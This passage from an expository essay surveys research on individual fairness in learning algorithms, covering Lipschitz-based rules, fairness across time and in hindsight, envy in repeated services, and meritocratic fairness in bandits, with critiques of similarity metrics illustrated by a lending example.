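A gentler slope gives near neighbours more similar chances, but it also gives identical people different outcomes more often and costs the lender more. In *On the (In)Compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, Xu and Strohmer (2024) object to noise on similar grounds, arguing that it blurs real differences in qualification and that enough of it turns decisions into a lottery in which qualifications are irrelevant. The objection is stronger at a slope of 2, where half of all applicants face a lottery, than at 10, where only a tenth do.

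The trade-off arises because a loan decision is yes or no. A lender that can vary a loan's amount or interest rate could adjust those terms gradually with the score, without a random draw. Identical applicants would get identical terms, and similar applicants would get similar ones.

### Learning under the Lipschitz condition

The lender in the table already knows what each score is worth. Xue and colleagues study a learner that has to find out. In their model, d numbers between 0 and 1 describe each person, and the average reward of each of two actions is a linear function of those numbers. The learner's policy p(x), the probability of the first action, must satisfy

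|p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖

in every round and for every possible pair of people, including people who never apply in the same round.

The *decision boundary* is the set of points at which both actions are equally good. Xue and colleagues prove that the best fair policy randomises only within a distance of 1/L from this boundary and gives everyone further away the better action. When the slope L is 5, the policy can randomise up to 0.2 either side of the boundary, and the example above uses half that distance.

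They also calculate how much average reward per person the best fair policy loses compared with the best unrestricted one. When L is 0, everyone must have the same chance and the loss is at its highest. For large L, the loss falls in proportion to 1/L², because a higher L narrows the lottery region and reduces the reward at stake inside it. In the table, doubling the slope from 5 to 10 cuts the loss to a quarter. The lender incurs this loss on every decision, however much it learns.

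Their main algorithm starts by tossing a coin for each person. This phase takes up 186 decisions in a run of 1,024, or 18%, and 1,244 in a run of 32,768, or about 4%. The coin tosses satisfy the Lipschitz condition perfectly, although Kilbertus and colleagues object to them on ethical grounds. After this phase, the learner estimates the rewards, computes the best fair policy by linear programming, and keeps that policy until the number of decisions has doubled.

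After the coin tosses, the algorithm adds no further exploration, because the lottery that fairness requires near the boundary keeps producing results for both actions. This works because the model is linear. The learner stops testing people far from the boundary and infers their results from those near it, which could mislead a lender if repayment does not follow a straight line. The method also needs people near the boundary. There may be none if the recorded characteristics take only a few values, and for such cases Xue and colleagues provide a UCB-style algorithm.

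Regret here means the reward lost compared with the best fair policy, so it excludes any reward lost to the fairness constraint itself. Up to logarithmic factors, it grows as √T over T decisions when the number of dimensions, d, is 3 or less, the usual rate for linear problems without a fairness constraint. When d is 4 or more, it grows as T^((d−2)/(d−1)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, regret over a million decisions would be about 1,000 in three dimensions, 10,000 in four and 215,000 in ten.

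The extra regret arises because the fairness constraint makes the best shape for the lottery depend on who else applies. Besides learning which action is better for each person, the learner must now learn how many people lie on each side of the boundary, as in the example with scores of 0.48 and 0.52. This can vary along the boundary, which has d − 1 dimensions, so there is much more to learn when a file has many features. Xue and colleagues prove that no fair learner can avoid the extra regret in the worst case. Their proof applies when L is below 1 and distance is the sum of the differences in each characteristic.

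In simulations with one to four dimensions, the loss due to fairness fell at close to the predicted rate for L between 3 and 10. Regret grew roughly as √T even in four dimensions, which is better than the worst case. Xue and colleagues suspect that their symmetrical test populations made the problem too easy, because the best policy gave everyone on the boundary the same chance of one half. They then built a population with three continuous characteristics and one categorical characteristic with six values, in which the chance under the best policy varied along the boundary. Regret in this population grew roughly as T^0.65, close to the predicted T^(2/3).

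They also ran the algorithm on two real datasets. The task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 in the first, which held 43,303 census records, and whether a worker had a job in the second, which held 73,462 records. Raising L from 0.25 to 4 increased accuracy over 32,768 decisions from 74.31% to 76.76% on the census data and from 54.01% to 57.47% on the jobs data, so the strict version was about two and a half to three and a half percentage points less accurate. But they measured the distance between two people using three composite scores that a statistical procedure had extracted from their records. Nobody had judged that people with similar scores deserved similar treatment, so the loss of accuracy could be quite different under a metric that a regulator would accept.

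### Applicants who aim for the cut-off

So far an applicant's score has been fixed. In *strategic classification*, people can make an effort to change their features and get a better decision. Suppose the cut-off is 0.7 and a loan is worth the effort of raising a score by up to 0.1. Someone at 0.60 raises their score to 0.7 and gets the loan. Someone at 0.59 does not try, and the lender refuses them. The two applicants start with almost the same score but differ in both the effort they make and the decision they get.

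Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, prove that a fixed threshold breaks the Lipschitz condition in both respects if different features produce sufficiently different scores. They instead draw the threshold at random from a distribution whose density never exceeds a set limit. The chance that the threshold separates two people is then at most that limit times the difference between their scores. If nobody changes their score, a threshold drawn uniformly between 0.4 and 0.6 gives the same slope of 5 as the earlier example. They use linear programming to find the most accurate distribution within the limit. Their procedure draws a new threshold for each person, so A and B can still get different decisions.

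For each pair of people, Zuo and Khalili divided the difference in their chances by the distance between them, and used the largest ratio as the measure of unfairness. On 5,000 simulated applicants with FICO scores, the strictest random threshold reduced this ratio from 4.42 to 0.10. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy that accounts for both kinds of error, fell only from 0.986 to 0.975. It fell much more on 18,692 law school records, where the task was to predict who would pass the bar exam. The mildest random threshold reduced the ratio from 3.16 to 0.56 and the F1 score from 0.680 to 0.587, and the strictest reduced them to 0.18 and 0.545.

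The FICO result provides little evidence about strategic behaviour, because the assumed costs were so high that no applicant would raise a score by more than 0.1, while the strictest limit forced the threshold to range over at least 10 points.

The ex post rule creates a different incentive. The lender must give the same answer to everyone within δ of each other, so an applicant can get a loan by moving within δ of somebody who already has one. Lv and colleagues call this peer imitation. An applicant's best move then depends on where the successful applicants are, whereas standard models assume that it depends only on the applicant and the rule. Lv and colleagues train their classifier on simulated populations in which people imitate successful neighbours.

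### Who decides who is similar

The choice of metric makes no difference to A and B, but it determines what the condition allows for everyone else. Dwork and colleagues' mathematics works equally well with a bad metric, and they describe justifying the metric as one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They expect the metric used in practice to be society's best current approximation.

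Fleisher argues that similarity cannot define fairness because judging who is similar already requires a view of what is fair. In his example, one university's admissions system learns to prefer white applicants, and its predictions are accurate because racism on campus and in the job market holds Black students back. Another university adds points to Black applicants' test scores to correct for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation, so a white applicant with 1400 and a Black applicant with 1250 count as similar. Each university can supply a metric under which its system satisfies the Lipschitz condition, so only a moral judgment can distinguish the two.

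One reply is that a metric collects many separate moral judgments, and the condition can then be used to find decisions that conflict with them. Fleisher finds this promising but points out that it gives up the claim to define fairness. That should matter little to a regulator, who needs a workable test more than a definition.

Several researchers have proposed obtaining the similarity judgments by asking human judges how similar pairs of people are, then fitting a metric to the answers. With enough judges, random errors cancel out, but Fleisher objects that biases the judges share do not, so they would become part of the metric.

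Machine learning could instead select the characteristics that best predict repayment and measure similarity by those. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, sees two problems with this. First, the model that selects the characteristics might itself be unfair, and testing it with the Lipschitz condition would require another metric, and so on without end. Second, many models usually have about the same accuracy but rely on different characteristics, and the data give no reason to prefer one of the resulting metrics over another.

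*Eliciting and Enforcing Subjective Individual Fairness* presents a method that needs no metric. The method asks a panel of judges, or particular individuals, which pairs of people should be treated alike, then minimises error subject to the constraints these pairs impose. The pairs need not fit any consistent measure of distance, so nobody has to choose between metrics, but biases shared by the people asked could still enter through their answers.

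Fleisher's most ambitious objection is that for some tasks no correct metric can exist. An admissions committee cannot choose between Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions and has the same grades and test scores as Bridget. Claire retakes the test and gains 20 points, but the committee reasonably remains undecided. Fleisher measures each candidate's distance from an ideal student. If indecision means equal distance, Bridget's distance equals Claire's both before and after the retake. But Claire has improved, so her two distances must differ, and no metric can satisfy all three requirements.

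The argument depends on treating indecision as equal distance. A similarity metric need not rank people, and it could place Bridget and Claire some way apart without implying that either is better. Its designers would still have to decide how much charity work makes as much difference as a science prize, and if the values behind them have no common measure, any answer is partly arbitrary. Fleisher suggests replacing the metric with a partial ranking of similarity, but concedes that this would constrain decisions less.

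Even with a perfect similarity metric, individual fairness would permit some unfair rules. Fleisher imagines a system that recommends rejecting every college applicant, and another that raises everybody's predicted risk of reoffending by the same unjustified amount. Both treat similar people similarly. Fleisher thinks the rejected applicants could rightly complain of unfairness, though a defender of individual fairness could call these rules unjust rather than unfair. Dwork and colleagues' optimisation excludes rejecting everyone only when that would give the decision-maker a higher loss than some fair alternative.

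Critics therefore recommend group measures, either alongside the Lipschitz condition or in its place. Fleisher wants both. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the supposed conflict between individual and group fairness rests on a misconception. Xu and Strohmer prove that the two can conflict mathematically. In their setting, if a model's predictions do not already satisfy statistical parity, the most accurate way of imposing it breaks the Lipschitz condition. This conflict depends largely on the metric, since their condition requires people with the same qualifications to get the same prediction whatever their group. A metric that treats a test score of 1400 in one group as similar to 1250 in another, as at Fleisher's second university, could remove some of the conflict.

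Eva would replace the individual condition. His proposal limits the difference between two groups' average risk scores to the difference between their actual rates of, for example, default, so it needs no metric between individuals. It cannot detect a lender that swaps the scores of a good and a bad applicant from the same group, because the swap leaves the average unchanged. Eva replies that other group measures would reveal such swaps if they were common, and that the Lipschitz condition detects them only with a metric that nobody knows how to construct.

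That reply does not work for A and B, whose files are identical. Giving A a 0.9 chance of approval and B a 0.1 chance would violate the Lipschitz condition under every metric, even though the average for their group could be exactly right. Whether their files should have been identical can still be disputed. If the lender starts recording postcodes and A and B live in different areas, the distance between them is no longer zero, and their chances can differ by as much as the metric allows for a difference in postcode.

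## Comparing people who arrive at different times

The Lipschitz condition limits how much the chances of similar people may differ. A lender can satisfy it every day and still give applicants with identical files different chances on different days. Suppose the lender uses Thompson sampling, and A and B have identical files, but A applies on Monday and B on Friday. On Monday, 8 of 10 earlier borrowers with that file have repaid, and A's chance of approval is 0.69. By Friday, 80 of 100 have repaid, and B's chance is 0.98 because the lender has learned more about such borrowers. An auditor who checks either day's policy would find no violation, since everyone with that file has the same chance on a given day.

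### Two rules for decisions made over time

Gupta and Kamble (2021), in *Individual Fairness in Hindsight*, define two rules that compare people across days. Each decision is a number between 0 and 1, such as the size of a loan as a fraction of the largest one available. Gupta and Kamble assume that everyone affected agrees on whether higher or lower numbers are better. For example, borrowers prefer larger loans and shoppers prefer lower prices. Let x_t be the decision for the person who arrives at time t.

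*Fairness across time* compares each decision with all past and future ones. For any two times s and t, it requires

|x_t − x_s| ≤ L·d(person s, person t),

where d is the similarity metric and L sets how strict the rule is. *Fairness in hindsight* compares each decision only with earlier ones, and only in one direction. Whenever s comes before t, it requires

x_t ≥ x_s − L·d(person s, person t).

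A and B are at distance zero, so under fairness across time the lender must give them the same loan whenever they apply. Under fairness in hindsight, if A came first, B must get at least as much as A and may get any amount more. Gupta and Kamble also consider versions in which L grows with the time between two decisions. This gives the lender more freedom with people who are similar but not at distance zero. It gives no more freedom with A and B, because L times a distance of zero is zero.

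The UCB lender broke both rules when it approved A and then refused B after A defaulted. If it had refused A and later approved B, it would have broken only fairness across time.

The two rules reduce the lender's returns further than the Lipschitz condition already does only when the lender has to learn how applicants repay. If it already knew this for every kind of applicant, it could work out the best fair policy on the first day and keep it.

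### Why early mistakes become permanent

Gupta and Kamble give the example of a bank that enters a new market and sees only each applicant's age. It does not know whether default becomes more or less common with age. The first applicant is 18, and the bank lends some amount m. To be fair across time, it must then lend m to every 18-year-old who applies later. If m turns out to be too small because the young are good risks, or too large because they are bad risks, the bank cannot change it.

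Suppose a full loan to an 18-year-old earns the bank 0.1 on average if 18-year-olds are good risks and loses 0.1 if they are bad risks, and smaller loans earn or lose proportionally less. A loan of size m then has a regret of 0.1(1 − m) per applicant if they are good risks and 0.1m if they are bad. The safest choice is half a loan, which has a regret of 0.05 per applicant in either case, or 500 over 10,000 applicants aged 18. The bank may learn which case is true after the first few hundred applicants, but it cannot then change the loan size.

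Gupta and Kamble prove that regret grows in proportion to the length of the run whenever two possible states of the world each have a single best fair policy and those policies differ. This condition holds in nearly every problem where there is something worth learning.

### Cautious Fair Exploration

Fairness in hindsight lets the bank start with small loans and offer larger ones later. Gupta and Kamble's algorithm, *Cautious Fair Exploration*, uses this freedom in two phases. It begins with a finite list of models, each of which gives the probability of every outcome for every kind of applicant and every loan size. One of the models is true, but the bank does not know which.

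The bank gives every applicant the same small loan, ε, while it explores. After each outcome, it updates the likelihood of each model, meaning the probability of all the results so far if that model were true. Exploration ends when one model's likelihood is more than T times that of every other model, where T is the length of the run.

The bank then treats the winning model as true. It computes the most profitable policy that satisfies the Lipschitz condition and gives everyone at least ε, and follows that policy to the end. The whole sequence is fair in hindsight because everyone gets ε at first and at least ε later, and the later policy never changes.

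The bank's regret has three sources. It forgoes profitable lending for as long as it explores. It may also pick the wrong model, but the chance of this is around 1/T, so the expected loss stays constant however long the run. Once it has learned who the bad risks are, it must keep lending them ε, at a cost proportional to εT. A smaller ε reduces this last cost but can prolong exploration.

How much longer exploration takes depends on how much small loans reveal. Gupta and Kamble take the two models that are hardest to tell apart and measure the average evidence that one outcome provides between them. If this evidence shrinks in proportion to ε^M as ε gets smaller, exploration lasts for about log T/ε^M applicants. The best balance is ε = 1/T^(1/(M+1)), and regret then grows no faster than

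T^(M/(M+1)) log T.

The table shows what this means for loans over a run of a million applicants.

| M | When it applies | Exploratory loan, as a share of a full one | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Default is as likely on a small loan as on a large one | one millionth | log T |
| 1 | The chance of default rises in proportion to the loan | one thousandth | √T log T |
| 2 | Defaults are common at every size, but the models' predictions differ only in proportion to the loan | one hundredth | T^(2/3) log T |

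The bank learns as fast from tiny loans as from full ones only in the top row. Gupta and Kamble acknowledge that this is unlikely in lending, because nearly everyone repays a small loan. Suppose the bank has two models for one kind of applicant, with default rates of 20% and 40% on a full loan and proportionally lower rates on smaller loans. If the true rate is 20%, the bank needs about 150 full loans on average before the first model is a million times more likely than the second. If it lends a thousandth of the full amount, such as $10 instead of $10,000, defaults occur once in 5,000 loans under the first model and once in 2,500 under the second. Exploration then takes about 225,000 applicants, nearly a quarter of the run.

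No other algorithm that is fair in hindsight can do much better in the worst case. Gupta and Kamble prove this with an example that has one kind of applicant and two possible worlds. A decision of size x earns x on average in the good world and loses x on average in the bad one. In the version with M = 2, every outcome is either +1 or −1, and the chance of +1 is (1 + x)/2 in the good world and (1 − x)/2 in the bad. The two outcomes are almost equally likely in both worlds when x is near zero, but a single decision of size 1 reveals which world it is. A learner with no fairness rule can make that decision and lose at most 1 over the whole run.

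A learner that must be fair in hindsight cannot take the risk, because in the bad world it could never lower its decisions again and would lose 1 on every later one. It has to keep its decisions low, where evidence is scarce, until it is nearly sure. Gupta and Kamble prove that no such learner can guarantee regret that grows as a power of T below 2/3 in both worlds. Over a million decisions, that means regret of about 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with at most 1 without the fairness rule. Even when small decisions are fully informative, the fair learner's regret must grow with log T, while an unconstrained learner's regret stays below a fixed limit.

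The algorithm needs decisions that come in small sizes. If the lender can only approve or refuse, approving one person with A's file obliges it to approve everyone with that file from then on, so it can never test a kind of applicant and then stop. It could instead apply the rule to chances, so that the probability of approval never falls, which is a case of M = 1. With a million applicants, the lender would approve one in a thousand. To distinguish a repayment rate of 80% from one of 60%, it would need about 150 outcomes, and therefore about 150,000 applications. B's chance of approval would never be lower than A's, but a random draw could still approve A and refuse B.

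Gupta and Kamble also assume that repayment behaviour never changes, and leave changing conditions to later work. If a recession doubled the default rate, a bank bound by fairness in hindsight could not reduce its loans to any kind of applicant, so it would have to lend at a loss or break the rule.

### Prices that can only fall

Fairness in hindsight reduces a learner's performance much less when cautious decisions are as informative as bold ones. *Algorithmic Challenges in Ensuring Fairness at the Time of Decision* (Salem, Gupta and Kamble, 2021) studies a learner that chooses a number, such as a price, for each of several groups. When a group receives a decision, it must have no reason to envy what any group is getting now or got in the past, after allowing for agreed differences. For example, the rule might cap the student price at 90% of the adult price, or the adult price at $5 more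 than young people pay. A firm that follows such a rule can lower a group's price but never raise it.

This rules out the usual ways of searching for the best price, which try values on both sides of it and narrow the range. A firm that starts with a high price and goes below the best one cannot raise it again. Salem and colleagues' algorithm compares results at two nearby prices to estimate how steeply profit is rising or falling, and uses the estimate to approach the best price without passing it.

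For two groups, with smooth profit curves that bend downwards everywhere, regret grows as √T up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can beat that rate, even without the fairness rule. For more groups, Salem and colleagues first offered a simpler algorithm with regret of T^(2/3) and conjectured that √T was possible. They achieve the √T rate for a wider class of smooth curves in the final version, which appeared online in 2025 and in print in *Operations Research* in 2026.

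The ban on going back adds almost no regret with these curves, but it can add more with others. Salem and colleagues point to two other studies of one-directional search in which the learner knows only that the curve has a single peak and no sudden jumps. There, the ban raises the best achievable regret from about T^(2/3) to about T^(3/4), or roughly from 10,000 to 32,000 over a million decisions. Learning is also easier in their model than in lending, because a reading at a cautious price is no harder to interpret than one at a bold price.

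### Consistency within a window

Another way to keep early mistakes from becoming permanent is to compare only decisions that are at most K steps apart, as *Preventing Disparate Treatment in Sequential Decision Making* (Heidari and Krause, 2018) does. The learner gives each person a score between 0 and 1, and the scores of two people within this window may differ by no more than the distance between those people plus a small allowance, γ. If γ is 0.1, A and B can get scores of 0.5 and 0.6 on the same day, but not 0.5 and 0.7.

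The window has to be finite for the same reason that fairness across time fails. Suppose every person has the same file and the correct score is always 1. If the window is infinite and the learner scores the first person 0, it can never give anyone a score above γ.

Their algorithm, *Consistently Follow the Leader*, can be added to any ordinary prediction method. It fits a model to the data so far and uses it to score each new person. If that score is too far from a recent one, the algorithm moves it to the nearest permitted value. Heidari and Krause prove that a permitted value always exists. They also prove that, if the models treat similar people alike, the algorithm needs at most K/γ extra steps before it can use a good model's scores unchanged. With a window of K = 100 people and γ = 0.1, that is 1,000 people. In the worst case, the scores rise in steps, with 100 people at 0.1, the next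 100 at 0.2, and so on.

Heidari and Krause tested the method by predicting violent crime from data on 1,994 American communities. An ordinary model with no consistency rule made predictions that varied so much that even successive ones met the rule only when γ was above 0.8. The method's accuracy fell as the window grew, and fell faster as γ shrank, but they judged it comparable to the ordinary model's. Data on individual incomes gave similar results.

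These findings do not carry over directly to a lender that explores. In Heidari and Krause's model, the learner sees the correct answer for every person, whatever score it gave, so it never needs to explore. A lender that scores B too low and refuses the loan does not find out that the score was wrong.

They compare the scores themselves because, they argue, people care mainly about what they receive, not the probabilities behind it. For yes-or-no decisions, however, they have to compare probabilities, because requiring the same answer for similar people can make learning impossible.

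Gupta and Kamble object that somebody has to choose the length of the window. If it is 100 people, a bank can refuse B only because 101 people applied after A. Fairness in hindsight never allows this. But a bank with a window could cut its loans gradually in response to a recession.

### Whether early applicants have a complaint

Fairness in hindsight protects people who arrive later, but it does not help A, who got $10 while the bank was exploring and later hears that B got $10,000. Gupta and Kamble argue that A's treatment can still count as fair, because at the time nobody similar had received more. They compare this to legal precedent, in which a ruling binds later courts but seldom reopens earlier cases.

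This defence is hard to reconcile with their refusal to count the passage of time as a relevant difference between people. They argue that if time counted, a bank could treat someone from one group well, later treat a similar person from another group badly, and cite the date as its justification. But if the date cannot justify treating B worse than A, it is unclear why it should justify treating A worse than B. Suppose a bank opens first in a poor district, explores there, and then expands to a rich one. The bank is fair in hindsight throughout, even though everyone in the poor district gets ε and people with identical files in the rich district get full loans.

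The bank's ignorance only partly excuses how it treats A. Cautious Fair Exploration keeps everyone at ε until the evidence for one model reaches T to 1, where T is the number of applicants. With a million applicants, the bank could have evidence of 1,000 to 1 that people like A are good risks and still give A the exploratory loan. A court that decides an early case conservatively is at least trying to decide that case correctly, whereas the bank sets the size of A's loan to benefit its later lending.

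Legal evidence of discrimination can also include what happened after a decision. Heidari and Krause describe how an American job applicant from a legally protected group can build a case of discrimination by showing that the employer rejected them and then kept seeking people with equal qualifications.

So A seems to have a complaint, at least when the decision has lasting effects. The lender may have an answer, since somebody has to go first, but that answer must justify placing the burden of learning on A, and the order of arrival is not enough by itself. Offering A a larger loan once the lender has learned enough would remove much of the grievance. Fairness in hindsight permits this but does not require it.

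### Envy between early and late users

Ben-Porat, Gafni and Markovetzki (2025), in *Envious Explore and Exploit*, measure how much people lose by arriving early. They model services that people use repeatedly, such as navigation apps. Every user arrives once per round, which could be a morning's commute. The reward of each option varies between rounds but stays the same within a round, so a route that is slow for the first driver is also slow for the next. All users have the same preferences, and the algorithm does not use their identities.

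In the simplest example there are two users and two options, and each option's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The first user always gets option 1, with an expected reward of 1/2. The algorithm then looks at the result. Half the time the reward was at least 1/2, and the second user gets the same option, for an average of 3/4. Otherwise the second user gets option 2, for an average of 1/2. The second user's expected reward is therefore

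1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/8.

On average, the second user receives 1/8 more reward than the first. The second user does better in 3/8 of rounds, worse in 1/8 and equally well in the remaining half. No algorithm gives the two users a higher combined reward, so the envy is a by-product of maximising that total.

Ben-Porat and colleagues define *envy* as the largest difference between any two users' total rewards. How fast it grows depends on who arrives first.

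If the order is random in every round, the gaps partly cancel out. Envy then grows with the square root of the summed variances of the gap in each round, usually as √T, apart from a factor that depends on the number of users. In the two-user example the variance is 1/12 per round, so after 10,000 rounds the difference in total reward has a standard deviation of about 29. The expected value of the largest gap at any point in the run is at most 48. Each user's total reward is about 5,625 on average, so the difference is under 1%. No algorithm of this kind avoids square-root growth unless the algorithm or the rewards are almost deterministic.

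If an adversary chooses the order, envy grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. In the example, a user who always goes first falls behind by 1,250 over 10,000 rounds.

Under *nudged* arrival, the system encourages users who are ahead to arrive earlier, for instance by sending them notifications. For any two users, the one with the higher total so far arrives first with probability at least (1 + δ)/2, where δ measures the strength of the nudge. If arriving later gives higher rewards on average, expected envy stays below a limit that does not depend on T. For two users in the example and a δ of 1/2, where the user who is ahead arrives first at least three-quarters of the time, the limit is about 70. The figure for random arrival is 48 over 10,000 rounds, and it exceeds the limit for nudged arrival only in runs of more than about 21,000 rounds.

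Simulations suggest that nudging works better than the limit implies. Ben-Porat and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 10,000 rounds for each of two settings, one with four options and the other with three. Envy grew in proportion to the number of rounds under adversarial arrival and to its square root under random arrival, and it barely grew under nudging. When they increased the number of users from 2 to 20, envy under random arrival rose and then fell, because only a few users in each round need to explore and the rest all get the same reward. Under nudging, envy kept rising, but more slowly than the number of users.

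A system can also limit envy by tracking each user's total reward. In the two-user example, Ben-Porat and colleagues' algorithm caps the difference between the totals at C. After a poor first result, it gives the second user option 2 only if no possible reward could push the difference above C. Otherwise it gives both users the same poor option. With C = 1, the combined reward is at least 1 + 1/16 per round, compared with 1 + 1/8 for the best algorithm and 1 for one that always gives both users the same option. A cap of 1 therefore preserves at least half the benefit of exploring. In the simulations, a cap of 10 preserved about 95% of it, though the proof covers only C = 1.

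Nudges and caps both require the system to remember who did badly before and to treat identical users differently because of it. They also require those users to come back. Most loan applicants do not return every day, so if A explores for B's benefit, there may be no later round in which B explores for A's. If the order of arrival is random, A and B at least have the same expected reward before either arrives. In practice, the order may depend on who lives near the first branch or who needs money most urgently, and the same kinds of people would then go first each time the lender enters a new market.

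## Choosing among candidates without favouring a worse one

So far, the lender has decided on each applicant separately. When it has only one loan per round and must choose among the applicants, a fairness rule can equalise A's and B's chances of getting the loan but not their results.

Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, set out the rule from which much of the research on this set-up starts. One candidate may have a higher chance than another only if their expected reward is strictly higher. If π_t(i) is candidate i's chance of selection in round t and μ_i is the expected reward from selecting them, then

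π_t(i) > π_t(j) only if μ_i > μ_j.

Under *meritocratic fairness*, the probability that the learner meets this condition for every pair of candidates in every round must be at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number fixed in advance. "Merit" here means only expected reward, which in the examples below is the chance of repayment.

The rule compares candidates by expected reward, whereas Dwork and colleagues' definition uses a similarity metric. Nobody has to supply the expected rewards, but the learner doesn't know them at the start. A lender that already knew every repayment rate could follow the rule without losing any expected reward, by always lending to the best candidate and drawing lots between ties. Following the rule reduces the lender's expected reward only because the lender has to learn the rates.

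### Equal chances until the evidence is clear

Meritocratic fairness requires that if two candidates might be equally good, neither has a higher chance of being chosen than the other. A lender with no data must therefore choose by an even lottery. Epsilon-greedy, Thompson sampling and UCB all break this rule early on. If one kind of applicant has repaid one loan and another kind has defaulted on one, epsilon-greedy with an ε of 0.1 chooses them with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05, although two loans are almost no evidence of which is better. A fair lender must choose more randomly than this at first, and can reduce the randomness only as evidence accumulates.

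Joseph and colleagues' algorithm, FairBandits, modifies UCB. In its simplest form, each option is a category of applicant, and every category has one applicant per round. The algorithm keeps a *confidence interval* for each category, a range that very probably contains its true repayment rate. Two categories are *linked* if their intervals overlap, and *chained* if a series of links connects them. The lender finds the category whose interval has the highest upper end, then chooses with equal probability among the applicants from that category and all those chained to it.

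Suppose applicants C, D and E have these intervals:

- C: 0.2 to 0.5
- D: 0.4 to 0.7
- E: 0.65 to 0.9

UCB would give E the loan because E's interval has the highest upper end, 0.9. FairBandits gives each applicant a 1/3 chance. C and D might both have a rate of 0.45, and D and E might both have a rate of 0.68, so the applicants in each pair must have the same chance. C therefore has the same chance as E, even though their intervals do not overlap and C is almost certainly worse. If the true rates lie in the middle of the intervals, the lender can expect about 0.22 fewer repayments per loan than if it lent to E.

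The candidates have equal chances only while a chain of overlapping intervals connects them. If D's interval narrows to 0.55 to 0.68 and the others stay the same, it no longer overlaps C's, and the lender drops C for good. D and E then each have a 1/2 chance. If D's interval narrows further, to 0.55 to 0.63, it no longer overlaps E's, and E gets every loan from then on.

This can take a long time. On each side of the observed repayment rate, the interval extends by

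√( ln((π(t + 1))² / 3δ) / 2n ),

where t is the number of rounds so far, n is the number of loans to that category and π is the constant 3.14. Suppose there are two categories, with true repayment rates of 80% and 60%, and δ is 0.05. If the observed rates match the true ones, the intervals separate after about 970 loans to each category. By then, lending to the worse category has cost the lender about 194 repayments.

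### The price of waiting

With k categories, FairBandits has regret of at most about √(k³T) over T rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. Its average loss per round becomes small only after about k³ rounds, compared with about k for UCB. For ten categories, that is about 1,000 rounds for FairBandits and 10 for UCB. For a hundred categories, it is about a million and 100.

Joseph and colleagues prove that no algorithm that follows the rule can improve on k³. They construct a case in which the possible repayment rates run from 1/3 to about 2/3 in steps of 1/(3k). Each category is randomly assigned one of two neighbouring rates, so any two adjacent categories have a one-in-four chance of being exactly equal. The lender needs about k² outcomes from a category to tell which rate it has. Until then the lender must treat all k categories alike, so collecting enough outcomes from each takes about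 k³ rounds. During those rounds the even lottery earns about 1/2 per round, while the best category would earn about 2/3.

The proof also covers a weaker rule that requires only equal chances for candidates with equal expected rewards. That rule alone is enough to cause the full loss in performance, because the lender has to choose before it knows which candidates are equal.

Some other fairness goals do not need an even lottery. Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, object that the usual algorithms accept losses from exploring in the early rounds because those losses are spread over the whole run. In their measure of regret, a higher value of the parameter q makes the fairness requirement stricter. With k options and T rounds, the best earlier algorithm had an average regret of about k^((q+1)/2)/√T, and nobody knew how much of this came from its uniform exploration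 phase. Their UCB-style algorithm reduces it to about √(k^max(1,q)/T), which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. For ten options and q = 2, this is about a third of the earlier algorithm's average regret.

### Files, groups and learners that say "I don't know"

Applicants in the same category differ, so Joseph and colleagues also study a version in which each applicant has a file. Each group has its own unknown function that turns a file into an expected reward, because the same file can predict different outcomes in different groups. For example, test scores might predict college success less well in a wealthy group whose members hire tutors. If A and B have identical files but belong to different groups, the lender may give them different chances once it has established that one is more likely to repay.

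How fast a fair lender can learn depends on how often it would have to say "I don't know". In the *KWIK* model (short for "knows what it knows"), a learner sees one case at a time and must either predict its value to within a small error or answer "I don't know". If it answers "I don't know", it then sees the result. A good KWIK learner rarely gives that answer.

Joseph and colleagues show how to turn a KWIK learner into a fair one. The lender runs a separate KWIK learner for each group. If any of them outputs "I don't know" for today's applicant, the lender chooses uniformly at random from the whole pool. Otherwise, the lender puts a small interval around each prediction and applies the chaining rule.

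The conversion also works in reverse. A fair learner can be used to estimate an applicant's repayment rate by having it choose between that applicant and an invented one whose known rate is raised in small steps. The learner may favour the real applicant only when it is confident that their rate is higher, so the invented rate at which its preference switches gives the estimate. If it gives both applicants the same chance at two or more steps, the answer is "I don't know".

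This link makes some fair learning problems manageable and others impractical. When expected reward is a linear function of the file, good KWIK learners exist, and the number of rounds a fair lender needs grows only polynomially with the number of groups and characteristics. The problem is much harder when people repay only if they meet every condition on an unknown list, such as having a degree, a clean driving record and no past default. If a file has d yes-or-no entries, a fair lender can need about 2^d rounds before it learns anything useful, which is over a million for 20 entries. With k groups, an unconstrained learner's total regret is at most about k²d, ignoring constants, or 80 for two groups and 20 entries. It keeps a list of possible conditions and shortens it as results come in. In the meantime, it can pass over good applicants for lacking something that turns out not to matter,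 which the fairness rule forbids.

### Dropping the groups

*Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) removes the groups and uses a single linear function for everyone. If A and B have matching files, they then have the same expected reward, so they must always have the same chance of being chosen. The single function also makes learning faster. Even with separate groups encoded in the new model, average regret becomes small after about d²k⁴ rounds instead of d³k⁶. With five groups and five characteristics, that is about 16,000 rounds instead of two million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

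They also count the people whom an ordinary learner mistreats by turning them down in a round where a less qualified person gets the job. A UCB-style learner does this in an ever smaller share of rounds, but the total number of people affected can still be large.

The new model lets the lender give more than one loan per round. If the lender has m loans, it ranks the chains by their highest upper bound and works downwards, lending to everyone in each chain. It draws lots only within the chain where the loans run out. If the number of loans is unlimited, the lender needs no lottery, so A and B always get the same answer when they apply in the same round.

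This consistency requires the lender to make some loans that it expects to lose money on, because it must approve everyone who is chained to somebody who might be profitable. Suppose F's expected profit lies between −0.3 and −0.1 and G's lies between −0.15 and 0.05. The lender approves G because G might be profitable. It must then approve F too, because F might be as good as G, even though F's loan will almost certainly lose money on average.

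This model does not correct for a biased record. Joseph and colleagues assume there is an accurate link between a person's file and their true quality that the lender can learn. If past discrimination has lowered repayment in some group, the rule permits the lender to favour others because of that lower repayment.

### A milder price when ties are rare

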